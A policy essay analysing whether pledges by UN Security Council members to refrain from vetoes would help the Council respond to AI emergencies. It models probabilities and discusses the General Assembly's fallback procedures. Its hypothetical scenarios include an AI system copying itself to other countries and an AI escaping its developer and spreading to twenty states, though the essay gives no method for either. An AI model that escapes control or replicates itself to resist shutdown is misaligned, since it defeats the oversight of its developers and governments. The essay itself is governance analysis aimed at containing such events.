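Security Council Report counts 36 vetoes on 30 drafts from 1990 to 2014, and 47 on 37 drafts from 2015 to 2024. The average number of vetoed drafts rose from 1.2 to 3.7 a year in the decade when more than a hundred governments signed pledges of restraint. Permanent members cast four more vetoes in 2025 and vetoed at least three drafts in 2026, on the Strait of Hormuz, the Iran sanctions panel and Western Sahara.

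This doesn't prove the pledges are useless. China, Russia and the United States cast all the vetoes after 2015, and none of them had made either pledge. Fourteen of the 37 drafts concerned the war in Syria, which began before either pledge existed. The count also includes drafts the pledges were never meant to cover, such as those on climate and weapons in space.

The record also does not show that the pledges work. France and the United Kingdom have kept their word, but they cast their last vetoes in 1989, about 26 years before they signed any pledge. Their voting record would probably look the same if they had not signed. A test would require a permanent member that was still using its veto when it joined, and so far no such member has joined.

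Objections can change a text before the vote, as happened with the draft on the Strait of Hormuz. According to Millennium Post's *Russia, China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening Hormuz*, Bahrain first proposed letting states use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open during the war with Iran. China, France and Russia opposed authorising force, so the sponsors limited the text to defensive means, and later removed the authorisation. On 7 April 2026 China and Russia vetoed it anyway, with eleven members in favour and two abstaining.

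France had not cast a veto in 36 years, but its objection still helped change the text. A French or British pledge may therefore be worth more than the voting record suggests, at least for drafts that do not involve force. A successful pledge might even increase recorded vetoes, because sponsors would have less reason to weaken or withdraw their drafts.

### How much depends on who joins

Suppose a draft has the nine votes it needs. China, Russia and the United States would each veto it with a probability of 50%, and France and the United Kingdom with a probability of 2%. These numbers are invented. If the five decide independently, the chance that nobody vetoes the draft is

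0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.120

or 12.0%. British and French pledges, if both governments always keep them, raise this to 12.5%. If China and the United States also hold back, as they might when the host is a third state, only Russia can still veto and the chance rises to 50%. Some broken promises would not ruin this result. If China and the United States each went back on their word in a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have vetoed, the chance would still be about 40%.

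But permanent members do not decide independently. China, for example, tends to veto together with Russia. The table below holds each member's overall veto probability constant and varies only how often their vetoes coincide.

| Pattern of vetoes | No pledge | France and the UK join | China and the US also join |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five decide independently | 12.0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| China and Russia veto the same drafts, and the US decides independently | 24.0% | 25% | 50% |
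| China and Russia veto the same drafts, and the US vetoes all the others | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| China, Russia and the US all veto the same drafts | 48.0% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is always 50% because Russia stays outside the pledge, but the pledge's contribution varies. If all three countries object to the same drafts, the American and Chinese promises add nothing, since Russia would block those drafts anyway. If the United States objects to exactly the drafts that China and Russia accept, no draft passes without the pledge.

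Recent practice is probably closest to the second and third rows. In both, China's promise alone would change no outcomes, because Russia vetoes the same drafts, and all of the gain in the last column would come from the American promise. China could therefore keep its promise while giving up little, and leave the veto to Russia. American negotiators would certainly notice that the United States has no ally outside the pledge that could veto drafts on its behalf.

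If the pledge let signatories suspend their promises after a non-signatory vetoed a certified draft, Russia could end it whenever it liked. It seems better to accept the imbalance and give Washington something else in return, such as help removing an American system from foreign servers.

### Three emergencies under a self-exempting pledge

In each of the following hypothetical scenarios, China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have joined a pledge, but each may still veto any measure on an emergency it hosts. Russia has not joined. Fifty states ask for certification on the third day after the alert, and under the deadlines proposed earlier, the Council votes on day 11.

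#### A third state with no protector

In a hypothetical case, a start-up rents computing power in a small country with no close ties to any permanent member. The start-up's AI system copies itself to machines in two neighbouring countries. The small country's government insists that everything is under control, but the copies keep returning. The certifiers confirm an emergency, and the sponsors propose that all three countries disconnect the system and admit inspectors.

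This draft would probably pass without a pledge, since no permanent member has much reason to protect the host. The pledge would mainly save time by preventing China and the United States from delaying the text over side issues, as they did with the COVID-19 resolution.

Russia might still object on principle. In November 2024 it alone vetoed a draft resolution on the war in Sudan. Its representative later told the General Assembly that a request for international forces should come "exclusively" from Sudan's leadership, according to the United Nations' *Russian Federation’s Recent Vetoing of Security Council Resolution on Sudanese Conflict*. Russia could use the same argument against sending inspectors to a country that had not invited them, even though inspectors are not soldiers. Sponsors should therefore try to get the host's written consent before the vote, even if the host gives it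 late and reluctantly.

#### A close ally of a permanent member

This time the system is running at a large site in a Gulf state with close ties to the United States. An American company developed it, and other American companies supply the chips. The government refuses to admit inspectors. Without a pledge, it could reasonably expect an American veto.

The pledge should make the United States abstain, but American lawyers might find two ways around it. First, the developer is American, so the United States could claim the exemption as a host too. Second, it could claim the exemption because an order to stop supplying chips would apply to companies on American territory. The drafter can rule out both claims with a sentence such as "A signatory may use this exception only against an order to inspect, disconnect or suspend a system on its own territory."

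With that wording, the draft has a good chance of adoption. In a comparable situation on 25 March 2024, the United States abstained and let the Council adopt a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza by fourteen votes to none, although Israel opposed the text. American officials then described the resolution as non-binding, so sponsors of an AI draft should say explicitly that it is a binding decision under Chapter VII.

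If the host were an ally of Russia, the pledge would change nothing. If it were an ally of China, China would abstain, but Russia might well veto the draft instead.

#### A permanent member

Now suppose an AI system escapes from a developer in the United States or China. The host state says its engineers are dealing with the problem and keeps the certifiers out. The certifiers still find an emergency, using evidence from foreign networks. Eleven Council members support a draft resolution ordering the system's suspension, and the host state vetoes it.

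A full self-exemption would let the host do so. Russia did much the same without one in February 2025, when it vetoed two European amendments to a resolution on its own war in Ukraine. The United Nations' *General Assembly Debates Russian Federation’s Security Council Veto of European Amendments* (2025) records that the amendments had won nine and eleven votes. Under the narrower exemption that covers only stronger measures, sponsors could at least get inspectors to the site.

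Sponsors might save part of the draft by leaving out the host and ordering every other country to disconnect its copies of the system. But the sample promise covers only drafts that place the same duties on every state where the system is running, so the other permanent members would be free to veto this one. The promise's drafter could relax that condition for cases where a host has used its exemption. That would help contain the system, but the Council would then be giving orders to every country except the one where the trouble began.

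States could also make the exemption harder to use. At a General Assembly debate in April 2024, Kenya proposed a "constructive veto", according to the United Nations. A permanent member would have to pair its veto with an alternative that at least one other permanent member, or a majority of the elected members, had agreed to. For AI, this rule would stop a host from offering a plan that nobody else supported. The United States could probably find a partner in Britain or France, and China could probably find one in Russia, so the rule would work better if it required a majority of the elected members.

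#### How common each case might be

Nobody has a reliable estimate of where AI emergencies are likely to occur, so the shares below are illustrative. We assume that half of all emergencies are losses of control and half are deliberate misuse. We place 90% of losses of control in permanent members because the United States and China have about 90% of the AI computing performance in the dataset described earlier. We place only 30% of misuse there because it can happen almost anywhere. We divide the rest evenly between close allies of permanent members and other third states.

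| Host | Share of emergencies | Chance of adoption without a pledge | Chance with the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third state with no protector | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Close ally of a permanent member | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Permanent member | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| All emergencies | 100% | 30% | 40% |

The chances of adoption are also invented. The 50% for allies is an average that treats half of them as close to the United States, where the pledge raises the chance from 10% to 90%, and leaves the other half at 10% because they can still count on a Russian veto. The 20% for permanent members allows for hosts that want a resolution because they need other countries' help.

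On these numbers, the pledge would save one draft in ten, and 80 percent of that gain would come from the allies. The gain would be 17.5 percentage points if every emergency were misuse, but only 2.5 if every one were a loss of control. A self-exempting pledge would therefore be useful mainly against misuse, where a host government is obstructing an investigation or cannot cope. It would offer little protection against loss of control, the risk that most alarmed the speakers at the Council in September 2026.

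The table also shows how much the exemption limits the pledge. Raising the chance of adoption in permanent-member cases from 20% to 37% would achieve as much as the whole partial pledge.

### What would remain after a veto

Even a pledge that fails to prevent a veto would give governments an agreed definition of an AI emergency before they had to argue about a particular one. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI in the General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022. Many of those governments could sign a definition even if the largest AI states did not. The United States and China could also use the definition to decide which incidents to report to each other.

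A veto in an AI emergency would block a binding order but would not cancel the certificate, provided the certifier is independent of the Council. Cloud companies could still use the expert finding to identify and delete copies, and hospitals could use it to prepare for patients. The Council had the reverse problem with Iran, where its orders were binding but it had no experts to monitor them. After China and Russia ended the sanctions panel, Britain's ambassador insisted that the sanctions themselves still bound every UN member, The National reports.

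#### Elected members' votes

In March 2026 a Russian draft on the war in Iran won four of the nine votes it needed. Nine members abstained, and the United States and Latvia voted against it. The draft would have failed however the United States voted, although Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* called the result a veto.

Elected members that sign an AI pledge could therefore make a difference, especially if they promise to support certified drafts that meet the agreed conditions. Suppose France and the United Kingdom vote in favour, the other three permanent members do not, and each elected member has a 70% chance of voting in favour. The sponsors need seven of the ten elected members and would get them about 65% of the time. If the elected members' promises raise each member's chance to 90%, the sponsors would succeed almost 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that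 the ten decide independently, which they often don't. Still, the gain is much larger than the half a percentage point from the British and French pledges in the earlier calculation.

If nine members reliably voted for a draft, a permanent member that wanted to block it would also have to veto it publicly. Without nine votes in favour, the draft would fail even if that member only abstained.

#### The debate after each veto

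Since 2022, every veto has led to a discussion in the General Assembly. Resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein and other states promoted, requires the Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The resolution invites the Council to send a report at least 72 hours before the debate and lets the member that cast the veto speak first. That member does not have to explain its veto, but Security Council Report found that every vetoing member had spoken in the debates held up to the end of 2025.

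According to Arrocha Olabuenaga's *Introductory Note to G.A. Res. 76/262 on a Standing Mandate*, Russia's veto of the climate draft in December 2021 helped bring about Resolution 76/262. He was the legal coordinator at the UN mission of Mexico, which belonged to the group behind the resolution. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 April 2022, with France, the United Kingdom and the United States among its 83 co-sponsors. At the first debate held under it, on a Chinese and Russian veto over North Korea, 79 delegations spoke.

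The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said on 26 October 2026 that there had been 21 such meetings (Geo News, 2026). The number depends on what one counts. In *PGA Remarks at the General Assembly on the use of the veto* (2026), his predecessor, Annalena Baerbock, had already called the 16 April debate the 21st. allAfrica counted only 15 uses of the mechanism before November, which fits the 13 debates Security Council Report lists to the end of 2025 plus the two later ones, on Hormuz and Iran.

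Veto use has risen despite the debates. India's ambassador counted 18 vetoes between April 2022 and 2024, compared with four in the previous two years, according to News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal" Veto Fixes*. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of that rise, so the debates may have deterred some vetoes, but any deterrent effect must be weak. The United Nations' *On Heels of Two Vetoes Cast in Security Council* records Brazil's complaint in 2024 that many of the meetings had served to amplify accusations.

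The debate on Western Sahara shows what a state hosting an AI emergency could expect. Russia vetoed the American draft on 30 October 2026, and the UN mission's mandate expired the next day. On 10 November the EU, France, the United Kingdom and the United States expressed regret at the veto, according to Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026). Russia replied that the draft had marginalised the Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, as Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* reported. By then the UN had begun closing the mission, and the debate could not reverse the veto.

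An AI emergency could get much worse in that time. The engineered epidemic in the earlier examples would grow about sevenfold in two weeks. Delegates could still use the debate to ask a host why it had rejected the certifiers' findings, and a certificate would help them ask better questions than usual. But the Assembly would need another procedure to respond quickly.

#### Uniting for Peace

Under the Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950, the General Assembly can recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members has stopped the Council from acting. Either nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session, and the Council vote is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. If the Assembly is not already in session, it can meet within 24 hours. The Council has used this route eight times, but did not use it between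 1982 and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The Assembly cannot issue binding orders as the Council can, but that might matter less than usual in an AI emergency, because a government does not need the Council's permission to disconnect machines on its own territory. A recommendation could be enough to coordinate the countries that want to act. If a system escaped from an American or Chinese developer and copied itself to twenty other countries, those countries could remove their copies even while the developer's government blocked any measure at home. This would not stop the original system from spreading again.

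Assembly recommendations have sometimes led to practical results. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe set one up. In 2016, outside the emergency procedure, the Assembly created a body to collect and preserve evidence of crimes in Syria. The Assembly could also help preserve evidence of an AI accident by asking companies and governments to send their logs to an independent archive.

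A recommendation from an emergency session needs two-thirds of the members that vote for or against it, a larger share than the November draft on civilian AI governance won in committee. A draft responding to an emergency with victims and a certificate would probably win more support than a general text on governance. The pledge could also make this route faster by including a sentence such as "If a veto blocks a certified draft, we will vote the same day to call an emergency special session of the General Assembly." The host might refuse to vote for the referral but could not block it.

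### The costs of leaving out the strongest states

The most obvious objection to a self-exempting pledge is the double standard. The Council could order the shutdown of a rented data centre in Kenya but not of a much larger one in Virginia or Guizhou. The veto already protects the permanent members in this way, and it protects their friends as well. The pledge would remove the protection for friends, so fewer states could escape Council action. Many governments would still dislike signing a text that lists the permanent members' privileges.

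Their signatures could also help entrench those privileges. Pakistan told the Assembly in October that the veto should be abolished or at least severely restricted. India, which wants a permanent seat, said that if the veto survives, all permanent members of a reformed Council should have it. Both might refuse to endorse an exemption for the current five permanent members.

The drafter could meet this objection by keeping the exemption out of the common text. Every signatory would make the same universal promise, and a permanent member that could not accept it would have to attach its own reservation. An illustrative clause might read:

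> Each signatory makes this promise for all AI emergencies. A permanent member that cannot yet accept it for emergencies on its own territory may say so in a separate statement. The statement lapses after five years unless that member publicly renews it. Other signatories do not endorse the statement.

France and the United Kingdom could then sign without a reservation. The narrower exemption could serve as a model for the United States and China. The change is substantive because each government would have to defend its own exception, and do so again every five years.

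False reassurance is harder to deal with. A pledge announced as a solution to runaway AI could easily do more harm than good, because governments that believe the Council will act may spend less on vaccines or put off arranging emergency shutdowns with cloud companies. In the illustration above, six out of ten drafts would still fail. The declaration's first paragraph should list the emergencies it does not cover, and governments should practise for the case in which the host vetoes every draft.

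The fourth cost is that the pressure would fall mainly on weak states. A company that expected trouble with a system might move it to the territory of a permanent member with an exemption. A third state wanting to keep its data centres out of the Council's reach might seek protection from Russia, which has made no pledge. A partial pledge would make Russia's protection more valuable by limiting the other permanent members' ability to protect their friends. Russia could also use the double standard to justify its vetoes. In the debate on Sudan, Russia's representative accused other Council members of pressing "postcolonial ideas" on the country.

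Technical help would make the arrangement fairer, especially if it were available before a host had to accept inspectors. The draft should also place duties on foreign suppliers, so that the country that rented out the site does not bear the whole burden. Neither measure would remove the imbalance, but a small country may still prefer an unequal pledge to none if its people are exposed to a virus or a runaway AI system in a neighbouring state.

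These drawbacks seem acceptable if the pledge makes the exemptions temporary and separate, but the expected gain is modest, so the drawbacks are much harder to justify if the common text makes the exemptions permanent.

### Signs that a partial pledge is working

Votes alone would not settle the question. To tell a 40% rate of adoption from a 30% rate with reasonable confidence, a statistician would need around 350 votes with the pledge and 350 without it. One hopes there will never be that many AI emergencies. An observer would do better to look at how governments behave in individual cases, and the following would be encouraging:

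- **A permanent member abstains when an ally is the host.** This is the best evidence, especially if the member has criticised the draft in public and its ally has asked for a veto.
- **Sponsors stop weakening their drafts.** An observer could compare the first and last versions of each text and count the days between the certificate and the vote. The Hormuz draft is a useful example of what happens without a pledge.
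- **Veto threats become rarer or more specific.** Security Council Report suggests that a think tank or university could document threats by interviewing Council members. Such a project should begin before the pledge takes effect, or there will be nothing to compare the results with.
- **Certified drafts reliably get nine votes.** Elected members that had signed would be doing their part even if a permanent member then vetoed the draft.
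- **Exempt hosts still cooperate with the certifiers.** A host that hands over logs while keeping its veto over a shutdown is accepting some outside scrutiny.
- **Reservations shrink.** The United States or China might let one lapse, or limit it to military systems.

The most discouraging sign would be a signatory claiming the exemption by calling an ally's emergency its own. Repeated Russian vetoes on behalf of China's partners would also be a bad sign, even if China technically kept its promise. The number of signatories would be weak evidence of success, since most of them have no veto. So would a year without vetoes, which may only mean that sponsors have given up on proposing resolutions.
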